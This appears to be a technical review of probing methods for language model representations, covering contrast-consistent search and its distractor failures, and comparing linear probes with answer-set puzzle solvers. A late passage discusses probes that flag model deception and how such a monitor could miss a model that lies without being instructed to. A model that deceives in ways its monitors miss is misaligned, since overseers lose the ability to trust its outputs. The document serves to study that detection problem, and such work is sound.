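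The α term may have encouraged the splitting, since it rewards using many classes, but it can't be the whole explanation because the same setting produced only five to eight effective classes for entities. The finer classes are not necessarily finer roles, however. Michael and colleagues note that their broader groupings of arguments also reflect surface patterns, such as an ARG0 usually appearing just to the left of its verb, and the splits could have similar causes.

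They describe the method as having high specificity and low power. When a hidden class matches a familiar category, the match is strong evidence that the category is prominent in the vectors, because the training labels did not contain it. When no class matches, the vectors may still encode the category, so the near-zero scores for laws and languages don't show that BERT fails to represent them.

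### Clusters without any labels

Clustering uses no labels, not even yes-or-no ones. It tends to group vectors by whatever varies most among them, often the identity or sense of individual words. In *Latent Topology Induction for Understanding Contextualized Representations*, Fu and Lapata (2022) looked for a network of 2,000 states in the last layer of BERT's base version, rather than separate clusters. Each word in a sentence belongs to a state, and the model also learns which states tend to follow one another. Fu and Lapata counted a state as aligned with a grammatical tag if at least 90% of its words had that tag. They found that 804 states aligned with a part of speech and covered 53.2% of the words. But when they replaced the learned states with random vectors, 392 states still aligned and covered 53.0%. They attribute this to the power of the network that reconstructs sentences from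 the states. Three annotators found only 22 of 144 unaligned BERT states uninterpretable, but the ratings have no random baseline, so it is hard to know how much of the meaning came from BERT and how much from people's ability to find a theme in a list of words.

### Searching for truth with a consistency rule

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) also works without labels, but it looks for one particular feature. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* to find out whether a language model represents a statement as true, even when the model's output is false. Labels would be a problem here because the people who provide them may be wrong or may not know the answer.

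"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" uses the fact that, by definition, a statement and its negation cannot both be true. For each question, the method builds a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and takes the model's internal vector for each version. The pair resembles a contrasting answer set with two candidates, except that nobody marks either one as correct.

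The two vectors differ most obviously in that one text ends with "Yes" and the other with "No". To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector and the average "No" vector from every "No" vector. A linear probe then assigns each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". The loss for the pair is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

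The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1. A probe could satisfy this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term requires one of the two to be close to 0. The table gives the loss for four possible outputs on the question about cats.

| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
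| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The probe's answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. The first and last rows have the same loss, but the average is 0.85 in the first, which classifies "cats are mammals" as true, and 0.15 in the last, which classifies it as false.

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, which they converted to questions with two possible answers. They compared CCS with zero-shot answering, which means asking the model directly and taking the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. The zero-shot figure below includes a correction that makes both answers equally frequent. The averages exclude the model T0, which had been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

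| Method | Accuracy, % | Variation between prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, corrected | 67.2 | 6.1 |
| CCS | 71.2 | 3.2 |
| Logistic regression with labels | 83.7 | 2.4 |

When Burns and colleagues tried to mislead the model UnifiedQA by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions, its zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

The CCS loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the higher accuracy, though they also described a way to decide without labels in principle. Similarly, *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false output from language models, trains the CCS probe without labels and then uses labels to decide which end means "true".

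### Any yes-or-no feature satisfies the rule

Burns and colleagues expected few features other than truth to be consistent in the same way. But Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy the loss perfectly.

Let h be any function that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, for example 1 if the question has more than five words and 0 otherwise. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a consistency term of [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. Its confidence term is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. The probe's answer to each question is h, so in this example it classifies questions only by length and still has zero loss.

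Most of Burns and colleagues' training sets had 600 questions, which allow 2⁶⁰⁰ different assignments of "yes" and "no", all with an optimal loss of zero. In Wang and colleagues' terms for indirect supervision, there is no separation, because the rule holds equally well whichever answers are true.

A second theorem from Farquhar and colleagues covers probes that are less than perfectly confident. For any probe, replacing p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ on any set of questions reverses its answers to those questions but leaves the loss unchanged, provided that the confidence term treats values near 0 and near 1 alike, which the original term did not.

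The theorems show that such probes exist, but they don't show that training finds them. As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, CCS uses a linear probe, which can't express every function of the vectors. This limit matters less when there is little data, because a linear probe can fit almost any assignment if there are fewer training vectors than dimensions. With more data, the outcome depends on which features are easy for a linear probe to find. Truth could still be the easiest, but that has to be tested empirically.

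### Planted words and a character's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues added competing features to the prompts to see whether CCS would find them instead. They compared CCS with two methods that use the same contrast pairs but no consistency rule. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the differences between paired vectors vary most, and k-means sorts the differences into two clusters.

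Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, movie reviews followed by the claim that the sentiment was positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. The unsupervised methods identified the sentiment well without the added words, but their accuracy dropped to chance (50%) with them. PCA and k-means sorted the prompts by the added word instead. Many of the CCS probes did so with 100% accuracy, while others that differed only in their random starting weights did not.

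This is surprising because both versions in a pair end with the same word, and CCS looks for something that reverses between them. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain it through combinations of features. Let L be 1 if the prompt claims "positive" and −1 if it claims "negative". Let S be 1 for a favorable review and −1 for an unfavorable one, and let W be 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed". The claim is true when L × S is 1. Within a pair, L reverses while S and W stay the same, so L × S and L × W both reverse. If the model has a direction for L × W, a probe that uses it satisfies the consistency rule but detects the added word. Subtracting the averages doesn't help, because both products average to zero over all prompts with the same claim.

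Truth and the distractor thus have the same form, and the probe will tend to pick up whichever varies more in the vectors. The vectors in these experiments still encoded sentiment, since logistic regression with labels continued to work well.

A more realistic distractor was a character's opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the sentiment. This doesn't show that they found a representation of her beliefs because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, the probe might only detect whether the word in her opinion matches the word in the claim.

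In a further experiment, Alice gave no opinion on the text in question, but earlier examples showed that she disliked capitalism and always gave the wrong topic for texts about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave wrong answers about companies, as Alice would, but stayed accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means remained accurate on all topics.

This result is less secure than the others. It did not appear in T5-FLAN-XXL, a model further trained to follow instructions. That model also resisted the explicit opinion until the prompt repeated it several times. Laurito and colleagues could not replicate one of the experiments on the same topic dataset with three other models, although they reproduced the effect of random words.

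Burns had anticipated part of the criticism in a 2022 essay. He argued that only a few features in a model would resemble truth, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because predicting text from the internet requires a model to track what many people and groups believe. Such beliefs are about as consistent as knowledge, so adding consistency rules might not exclude them.

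### How little the consistency term contributes

The consistency rule that motivated CCS may also explain little of its success. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, CCS agreed with PCA, which does not impose the rule, more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would. Farquhar and colleagues also cite Emmons's observation that PCA on contrast pairs achieved 97–98% of CCS's performance in the original experiments.

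Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested this by training probes on each part of the loss alone. They used the language model Llama-2-7b and 30 random starting points for each dataset. The table gives average accuracy in percent on the five datasets where ordinary CCS worked reliably.

| Dataset | Both terms | Confidence only | Consistency only |
|---|---|---|---|
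| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 |
| Locations of cities | 99 | 98 | 70 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 |
| IMDb movie reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 |

Removing the consistency term lowered the probe's score by at most six points, whereas removing the confidence term lowered it by between 26 and 35. Schouten and Bloem found that the confidence term pulls the probe toward directions in which the vectors vary a lot. Because of how the pairs are constructed, truth is one of the features that vary most in these datasets. The useful information came mainly from the contrast pairs, as it does from a well-designed answer set.

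The consistency term does badly alone because a direction in which nothing varies gives probabilities near 0.5 for both statements, and these add up to 1 without meaning anything. Schouten and Bloem propose requiring consistency relative to the overall variation. When one adds the two vectors of a pair, a feature that reverses between them cancels out, so they look for directions n in which the sums vary much less than the original vectors:

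(CᵀC − XᵀX) n = λn.

The rows of C are the sums, and X contains all the original vectors. The most consistent directions have the most negative values of λ. This equation has an exact solution, so the result doesn't depend on random starting weights. The method was about as accurate as CCS.

The method also finds the next-best directions. If one direction stands out, the pairs probably isolate a single feature. COPA, a set of questions about causes and effects, had two prominent directions. The stronger one represented whether an answer was pleasant or unpleasant, as in "His guests were gracious" and "His guests went hungry". The second identified the plausible answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS probe. The equation showed that the data contained more than one feature, but Schouten and Bloem had to read examples to find out what the first direction meant and use labels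 to check the second.

### Repairs from 2024 to 2026

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove distractors before training. They averaged the two vectors of each pair, clustered the averages, and normalized each cluster separately. In the movie reviews, a cluster might contain all the "Banana" prompts. Within it, W is constant, so L × W is the same as L, and subtracting the average "positive" and "negative" vectors removes it. With Mistral-7B, this raised accuracy on sentiment from 0.53 to 0.77 for CCS and from 0.51 to 0.81 for PCA. Logistic regression with labels reached 0.94.

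Whether the repair works depends on what the clusters capture. In the same example, if the clusters separated favorable from unfavorable reviews, S would be constant within each cluster, so the procedure would erase the sentiment instead. Laurito and colleagues also state that their method cannot distinguish a model's knowledge from knowledge it simulates for a character.

Another repair, proposed by the research group EleutherAI, adds a second consistency rule called paraphrase invariance, which requires a probe to give similar probabilities to statements with similar meanings. This should exclude features that depend on wording, but not Alice's opinion, since her view of a movie stays the same however the statement is worded.

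*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses the model's predictions instead of its internal vectors. Its algorithm searches for true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, it reached 90.9% accuracy against 63.0% for CCS, and on a set of math problems it reached 77.0% against 67.0%. The comparison gave CCS an advantage, because the CCS figures come from the best layer and the better of the two orientations.

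These gains may not carry over to data with strong distractors. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS, PCA and several other methods on such data, mostly with Llama 3.1 8B. When a character in math problems endorsed one of two solutions at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. For most methods, extra punctuation lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changes of tense lowered it by less than two. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the character's approval was more prominent in the model's vectors.

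Even when the prompts asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods, including a probe trained on labels for an easier task, produced answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Only combinations of many PCA directions avoided this error. Those combinations, and probes that added easy labels to the CCS loss, sometimes helped but were not reliable across the full range of tests.

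Most methods also did poorly at detecting malicious computer commands when nearly all the training examples were harmless. In another test, every method was roughly as confident about political opinions as about math, although the opinions had no correct answer. Canavan and colleagues could measure these failures because they had labels for the test data. CCS was designed for situations without such labels, where the failures might go unnoticed.

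### Where the evidence comes from and what it identifies

If researchers withhold the target, the structure they find is less likely to have come from the labels, but they can be less sure it is the one they were looking for.

The training labels in latent subclass learning did not distinguish people from dates, so the probe's class for people is better evidence that ELMo encodes the distinction than the same score from a direct probe would be. Michael and colleagues could identify the class only because they had human labels to compare it with afterward. Their data has no such labels for the hidden classes that split PropBank's roles, and it remains uncertain whether those classes represent meaning or position.

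CCS trains without labels, so labels cannot have supplied the structure. But so many features satisfy the consistency constraint that we can hardly identify the one the probe has found from a low loss. High accuracy on a labeled dataset identifies the feature for that dataset, but the movie reviews show that adding a single word can change the result.

The same trade-off would apply to chunk patterns. A researcher could train a latent subclass probe on Electra's embeddings to tell intact sentences from sentences with their chunks in the wrong order. If the hidden classes matched the fourteen patterns, that would be stronger evidence that the embeddings themselves group sentences this way than the solver's near-perfect score is. If the classes instead matched the subject's number or the vocabulary, that would show which features are prominent in the embeddings, but the embeddings might still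 encode the fourteen patterns.

Researchers can identify what a method has found without labels, but they still have to specify something. Farquhar and colleagues ruled out truth as what their probes had found by using prompts for which truth and a rival feature gave different answers. Pasupat and Liang used altered tables in the same way for logical forms. The wrong candidates in an answer set exclude the rivals that their designers thought of, whereas the consistency rule excludes only features that fail to reverse between a statement and its negation.

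## Choosing between direct and indirect tests

When researchers know which structure they want to find, they can either train a probe on labels for it or build it into an answer set. Much of the argument for answer sets is that probes may learn the task themselves or rely on accidental patterns in the data, but removing the labels does not prevent either problem.

### How much the tester can learn by itself

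For the fourteen chunk patterns, a linear probe has 14 × 768 = 10,752 weights and fourteen constants. The three-layer feed-forward baseline for the language puzzles is far larger, with about 23.7 million weights. Merlo and colleagues trained it on 1,600 puzzles, not counting those used for tuning.

| System | Adjustable values | Training examples | Values per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe for fourteen patterns | 10,766 | 2,576 sentences | 4 |
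| Single-sentence solver | 106,603 | 2,576 questions | 41 |
| Two-level puzzle solver | 178,126 | 1,600 puzzles | 111 |
| Feed-forward puzzle baseline | 23.7 million | 1,600 puzzles | 14,800 |

(The row for the probe assumes that it trains on as many sentences as the solver has questions.)

The objection that the tester learns the task is therefore stronger against the baseline than against the probe. The baseline receives 5,376 numbers per puzzle, more than three times the number of training puzzles, so even one linear layer could fit almost any set of answers to those puzzles. The linear probe, by contrast, has more than three times as many training sentences as dimensions, which leaves it too little freedom to fit arbitrary labels.

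The indirect design can be defended on the grounds that the number of weights is a crude measure of how much a system will memorize. The two smaller solvers have to pass everything through five noisy numbers, and the two-level solver still did well on puzzles with much more varied words than those in its training set. A solver also has to learn the rules of the sequence, which are not in the embeddings, whereas a probe does not. The puzzles are therefore suitable for studying how a system combines facts about several sentences, but unnecessarily complicated for testing whether one embedding contains a chunk pattern.

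### Where the two designs converge

The single-sentence solver is less different from a linear probe than its architecture suggests. It compares its predicted embedding ê with a candidate's embedding c by cosine similarity:

cos(ê, c) = (ê / |ê|) · (c / |c|).

For a given prediction, the solver scores each candidate by scaling its embedding to length 1 and taking a weighted sum of the embedding's 768 numbers, with the prediction's numbers as weights. A linear probe's score for a label is also a weighted sum of an embedding's numbers. The solver's encoder can process the input sentence in complicated ways, but the score is linear in the scaled candidate embedding.

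If the solver predicted the same embedding for every input with pattern 12, the 768 numbers in that embedding would work as the weights of a probe for pattern 12. With Electra's first-token vectors, the solver chose the right candidate in more than 99% of the questions, so such weights would have to rank sentences with the right pattern above nearly all others. A linear probe should therefore do very well on the same sentences. This follows from how the solver chooses, but no published experiment seems to have checked it.

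Success in either design supports much the same conclusion, that a weighted sum can separate the patterns in Electra's embeddings of these sentences. To show that Electra encodes the patterns, and not only that they can be decoded, both designs also need new vocabulary in the test, an untrained encoder for comparison, and controls for features that accompany the patterns.

Neither design shows that the language model uses the patterns, but a linear probe makes this easier to test. The probe's weights are directions in the embedding space, so an experimenter can remove those directions from the model's vectors and see how its predictions change, as in amnesic probing. The solver's nonlinear encoder has no such directions to remove. Latent traversal does not help because it changes only the solver.

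### Reading a low score

LaBSE, which was further trained on translated sentence pairs, scored only 0.43 in the single-sentence experiment. Nastase and Merlo conclude from this score and MPNet's 0.669 that "structural information is lost" when training optimizes embeddings for meaning. Another possible explanation is that the embeddings still contain the information but this solver can't extract it.

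The design of the questions makes it possible to calculate the expected score of a solver with partial knowledge. Suppose a solver can sort the eight candidates into groups but cannot tell the members of a group apart. It has to guess within the right group, so its expected score is the average number of groups among the candidates divided by eight. For example, a solver that recognizes only whether the subject is singular or plural would have an expected score of 2/8, because at most seven patterns have a singular subject and at most seven have a plural one, so the eight candidates always form two groups.

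| What the solver can recognize | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.125 |
| Whether the subject is singular or plural | 0.25 |
| How many prepositional phrases there are | 0.35 |
| Both of these | 0.60 |
| Everything except the number of the second prepositional phrase | 0.85 |
| The whole pattern | 1 |

(These figures are an independent calculation, which assumes that the wrong candidates' patterns are a random selection from the other thirteen.)

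LaBSE's score of 0.43 is higher than a solver would get by only counting prepositional phrases, and lower than it would get by also knowing the subject's number. A solver could reach this score by counting the phrases, which sentence length also reveals, and using a weak signal about grammatical number. If the solver did this, the further training would have preserved the sequence of chunks and obscured only their grammatical number, and "lost" would be an overstatement. Other combinations of partial knowledge could produce the same score. A confusion matrix for LaBSE, which counts how often the system mistakes each pattern for each of the others, would distinguish them, but the matrices that Nastase and Merlo print are for Electra.

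The solver may also have failed because of its own design or training. If LaBSE stored the patterns in a form that no weighted sum could recover, the solver could not pick out the right candidates, however powerful its encoder. Nastase and Merlo also report training all their systems with the same learning rate and 300 passes through the data. Settings that work for Electra may not work for embeddings with a different geometry.

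Direct evidence shows that the geometry does differ. Nikolaev and Padó (2023) studied BERT-like models specially trained to produce whole-sentence vectors in *Representation biases in sentence transformers*. They found that two sentences get similar vectors mainly when they have the same nouns as participants. A shared predicate, long modifier or adjunct matters less, and the exact roles of the participants hardly matter. This suggests that "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" would get similar vectors.

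This finding makes Nastase and Merlo's interpretation more plausible, because further training seems to make embeddings reflect more of who and what a sentence is about and less of how its parts relate. It also shows why the task is hard for such embeddings. The right candidate has the same chunk pattern as the input but usually different nouns, while a wrong candidate may share the input's nouns. However, the finding concerns similarity between whole vectors, and a feature can be easy to decode even if it contributes little to that similarity.

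Direct probes also produce misleading failures. In their 2025 study, Nastase and Merlo ran linear probes from the FlashHolmes benchmark on RoBERTa's first-token vector. On eight tests of agreement between a determiner and a noun, such as "this book" and "these books", the scores were all between 0.333 and 0.336. If the score is the average of the F1 values for two equally common labels, a probe that always gave the same answer would score almost exactly that, so these probes seem to have learned nothing. Yet a linear probe for the subject's number scored 0.771 on the same kind of vector, and in the single-sentence experiment of 2024, the chunk solver chose the right candidate in about 89% of cases. RoBERTa's first-token vector evidently does contain information about number.

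A positive control would make failures easier to interpret. A researcher could add a small vector to each LaBSE embedding, using the same vector for all sentences with the same chunk pattern, and lengthen these vectors until the solver succeeds. If a tiny addition were enough, the solver's original failure would be good evidence that LaBSE's embeddings contain no comparable signal. If the solver needed a large addition, its original failure would be weak evidence about LaBSE.

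### Tests without any training

Tests that train no classifier avoid arguments about what the classifier has learned. In *Is Probing All You Need?*, Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty use the term "indicator tasks" for tests that query the vectors directly, usually by measuring how similar they are. They argue that simple probing tasks reveal little about vectors that depend on context, while complex ones often need complex classifiers, which may solve the task by themselves. An indicator task can be complex without this risk because it has no training set to overfit.

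The two cases concern attempts to erase information from word vectors. In the first, a linear probe could no longer detect gender associations in BERT's vectors after the erasure, but words with such associations still had neighbors with the same ones. The Word Embedding Association Test, which measured whether one group of words was closer to words about careers and the other to words about family, supports the neighbor result. The effect size fell only from 1.17 to 1.13, and anything above 0.8 counts as large. These results convincingly contradict the probe's, though this is unsurprising. The erasure method was designed to defeat linear classifiers, so a linear probe was the wrong test of whether it had worked.

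Levy and colleagues tried to erase tense, number, person and other grammatical properties from word vectors in English, Spanish and Hebrew. They compared two procedures. The stepwise procedure changes the vectors for one property before moving on to the next. The other calculates all the changes from the original vectors and applies them together.

The indicator for this case uses 2,000 sets of four words for each language, such as "walked", "hiked", "strolling" and "bumped". "Strolling" is the odd one out in form, and "bumped" is the odd one out in meaning. Cosine similarity between the vectors determines which word counts as the outlier. The table gives the English results in percent. The last column gives the percentage of sets in which neither the form outlier nor the meaning outlier was chosen, and the bottom row gives the results expected from guessing.

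| Word vectors | Probe's F1 | Outlier in form chosen | Outlier in meaning chosen | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8 | 9.4 | 77.5 | 13.2 |
| Stepwise erasure | 46.4 | 20.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| Erasure at the end | 64.2 | 3.6 | 88.7 | 7.7 |
| Guessing | 37.5 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Stepwise erasure removed more grammatical information, as measured by the probe. Levy and colleagues prefer the other procedure because it made the outlier in form harder to find and the outlier in meaning easier to find. Results in Spanish and Hebrew were similar.

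But the indicator doesn't show that stepwise erasure left more grammatical information behind. All three of its figures moved toward chance, as they would if the procedure had damaged the vectors generally. The other procedure's low figure of 3.6% doesn't mean that the grammatical information was gone either, since the probe still found plenty of it. Only one of the two outliers can be chosen, so the indicator measures how strongly form and meaning each affect similarity, while the probe measures whether a weighted sum can recover the form. The results are compatible, and together they suggest that stepwise erasure removed more grammar and did more harm to meaning.

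Levy and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether indicator tasks can detect a property that a linear classifier could separate. For chunk patterns, an obvious indicator would be the untrained baseline that picks the candidate with the nearest raw embedding. It would probably do badly, because a wrong candidate often shares more words with the input than the right one does. Success would be strong evidence of structure in the embeddings, since nothing was trained that could have created it, but failure would be little evidence against it. Indicators also have no standard recipe. A probe needs a property and a classifier, whereas an indicator has to be designed for each question.

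### What the mistakes reveal

The best argument for answer sets is that a wrong choice shows which rule was broken. Merlo and colleagues contrast their puzzles with collections of sentence pairs, which researchers often use with yes-or-no classifiers. They object that this combination doesn't show how a language model encodes linguistic information or whether it uses that information in its decisions. They think the errors in a puzzle's wrong answers help explain why a system chose one answer over another.

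For single sentences, a direct probe's confusion matrix gives the same kind of diagnosis. If a probe for the fourteen patterns mistakes "the program of the experiment" for "the program of the experiments", it has missed the number of the second prepositional phrase. Nastase and Merlo use confusion matrices to analyze their solver. The probe's matrix also covers all 182 confusions between two different patterns, while a single question can show only confusions with the seven wrong patterns it contains.

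Puzzles can diagnose errors for which a pattern probe has no label. A list of chunk patterns does not include "grammatical but does not continue the sequence" or "correct in form but with the wrong participant as subject". To separate these errors, a researcher needs candidate answers that contain them. However, the diagnosis applies to the solver's choice of answer. When the language model only supplies frozen embeddings, it does not choose an answer, so Merlo and colleagues' objection about use applies to their own solvers too.

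Mistakes are also less informative when they have no clear pattern. When the two-level solver was trained on type I spray/load puzzles and tested on type III, its errors were spread fairly evenly over four main kinds, including missing and wrong prepositions. No single broken rule explains these errors. The solver may instead have received a poor signal from unfamiliar words.

### What each design costs

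Merlo and colleagues say that developing their templates takes expertise and time. For the change-of-state and object-drop verbs, they selected 30 verbs per class in each language, checked the phrases that a language model proposed, and had two native or near-native speakers evaluate the puzzles. They consider this work essential to making the puzzles difficult and informative. Each dataset contains 9,000 puzzles.

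Labels for a direct probe can take much less work to produce. FlashHolmes covers 216 tasks in morphology, syntax, semantics, discourse and reasoning, all with the same type of linear probe. Adding another task mainly requires another set of labeled examples. An automatic parser can supply the labels for natural text, but they will include the parser's mistakes.

The difference in labelling effort almost disappears once the templates exist. Merlo and colleagues call a template "an implicit annotation of the underlying linguistic properties", and the program that fills it could also output each sentence's chunk pattern as an explicit label. Anyone who has built an answer set for chunk patterns therefore already has the data for a direct probe, and there is little reason not to run both tests.

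### When the property is already known

A direct probe is the natural choice when researchers know what they want to detect and need to classify each new case. For example, an engineer who wants a warning whenever a language model is being deceptive needs a score for each answer. A linear probe provides one with almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the vectors. The engineer doesn't need to know whether deception would emerge as a category without labels.

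Labels are an advantage when they are available. Burns and colleagues found that a linear classifier with labels was clearly more accurate than contrast-consistent search. The 2026 study with shuffled controls also used direct probes for a known property, namely whether transplanting an internal state would succeed.

The main uncertainty is how such a probe generalizes. In the tests by Canavan and colleagues, even a probe trained on labels for an easier task tracked the leaning of political statements more than their accuracy. A deception probe could fail similarly. If all its examples of deception came from prompts that told the model to lie, it could score well by detecting the instruction, and might then miss a model that deceived without being told to.

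To help keep a probe from learning a substitute for the property, the training data should, like a good answer set, include cases where one is present without the other, such as a model that tells the truth despite an instruction to lie. Researchers can include these cases in labeled data without switching to indirect supervision. They also need to test the probe in situations unlike those in training, because a probe that learned a substitute could still score well on more of the same data.

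### The nearest existing comparison

No published experiment appears to have run both designs on the same embeddings, sentences and structure. Nastase and Merlo's 2025 study comes closest because it applied linear probes and the chunk solver to the same four models. The table shows the probes' scores on averaged token vectors.

| Model | Average over syntactic tasks | Number of the subject | Agreement across a prepositional phrase | Sequence of top-level constituents |
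|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.752 | 0.808 | 0.643 | 0.398 |
| RoBERTa | 0.723 | 0.813 | 0.757 | 0.334 |
| DeBERTa | 0.795 | 0.766 | 0.868 | 0.349 |
| Electra | 0.819 | 0.752 | 0.971 | 0.365 |

The solver found chunk patterns almost perfectly in BERT and Electra but failed with DeBERTa, even though DeBERTa has the second-best average on the syntactic probes. Nastase and Merlo suggest that DeBERTa organizes its embeddings differently because it processes each token's content and position separately. They may be right, but the results don't isolate the effect of this design, because the probes and the solver tested different properties on different sentences.

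The columns show that a model's rank depends on the property tested. Electra is the best of the four on agreement across a prepositional phrase and the worst on the number of the subject. The agreement test comes from a collection of sentence pairs, so the probe presumably has to tell a grammatical sentence from one with the wrong verb. Neither the subject's number nor the verb's is enough on its own, since both singular and plural subjects occur in correct and incorrect sentences. A linear probe can succeed only if the vector contains some trace of the mismatch between subject and verb. Electra learned to spot words that don't belong, which would leave such a trace.

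Chunk patterns don't require a system to detect clashes, because all the sentences are grammatical. The subject-number test is closer to what the solver needs, but it doesn't single out DeBERTa either. Electra scores only 0.752 on this test, yet the solver makes hardly any mistakes with Electra. A likely reason is that the sentences differ. The subject-number test goes back to Conneau and colleagues' tasks, which use varied natural text and different decisive words in training and testing, while the solver's sentences all come from one list of phrases.

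### A matched comparison

A fair comparison would use one pool of sentences, with some phrases reserved for testing. It would test four systems on the same eight-way questions about the same embeddings.

| System | Training signal | What it adds to the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest raw embedding | None | The score without a trained tester |
| Linear probe | Fourteen labels | The simplest direct test |
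| Compressed probe, with the solver's encoder and five latent numbers | Fourteen labels | The effect of the solver's architecture |
| Solver | The right candidate | The effect of withholding the labels |

The probes can answer the questions too. For each candidate, a probe calculates the probability that the input and the candidate have the same pattern:

Σ pₖ(input) × pₖ(candidate), summed over the fourteen patterns k.

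The candidate with the highest score is taken as the answer, so chance accuracy is 12.5% for every system. The researcher can also compare how many bits transmitting the correct answers takes as training proceeds.

Each of the solver's questions contains nine sentences, while a probe's labeled example contains only one, so both should learn from the same set of distinct sentences. The researcher should repeat the experiment with several amounts of data. Every pattern should appear equally often among the wrong candidates, so that the solver gains nothing by favoring rare ones. The researcher should also compare each trained system with an untrained encoder and with a version of the task that uses arbitrary groups of nouns. These groups would serve as the probes' labels and determine the right candidate for the solver.

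*Investigating semantic subspaces of Transformer sentence embeddings through linear structural probing* (Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) could provide a further system. Its method looks for a part of the embedding space where the distances between sentences fit a task. The method learns from sentence pairs, like the solver, but is linear, like the simplest probe. It could learn chunk patterns from pairs labelled as having the same pattern or different ones. The paper tested semantic similarity and inference between sentences in encoders, generative models and models that combine the two. Results differed considerably between model families but little between model sizes. If this also held for grammar, results from small encoders would be a better guide to larger models of the same family than to other families of the same size.

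If the linear probe matched the solver on new phrases, withholding the labels would have no measurable benefit for this structure, and the linear probe would be enough. If the compressed probe matched the solver and both beat the linear probe, the architecture would explain the improvement. Only a solver that generalized better than the compressed probe would provide evidence that indirect supervision itself helps.

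The same experiment could settle whether further training destroyed the patterns in LaBSE. If a linear probe identified them well, that would show they had survived. If every system failed, even with much more data and after passing a positive control, the claim that the structure is lost would be far more credible than it is from one solver's score alone.
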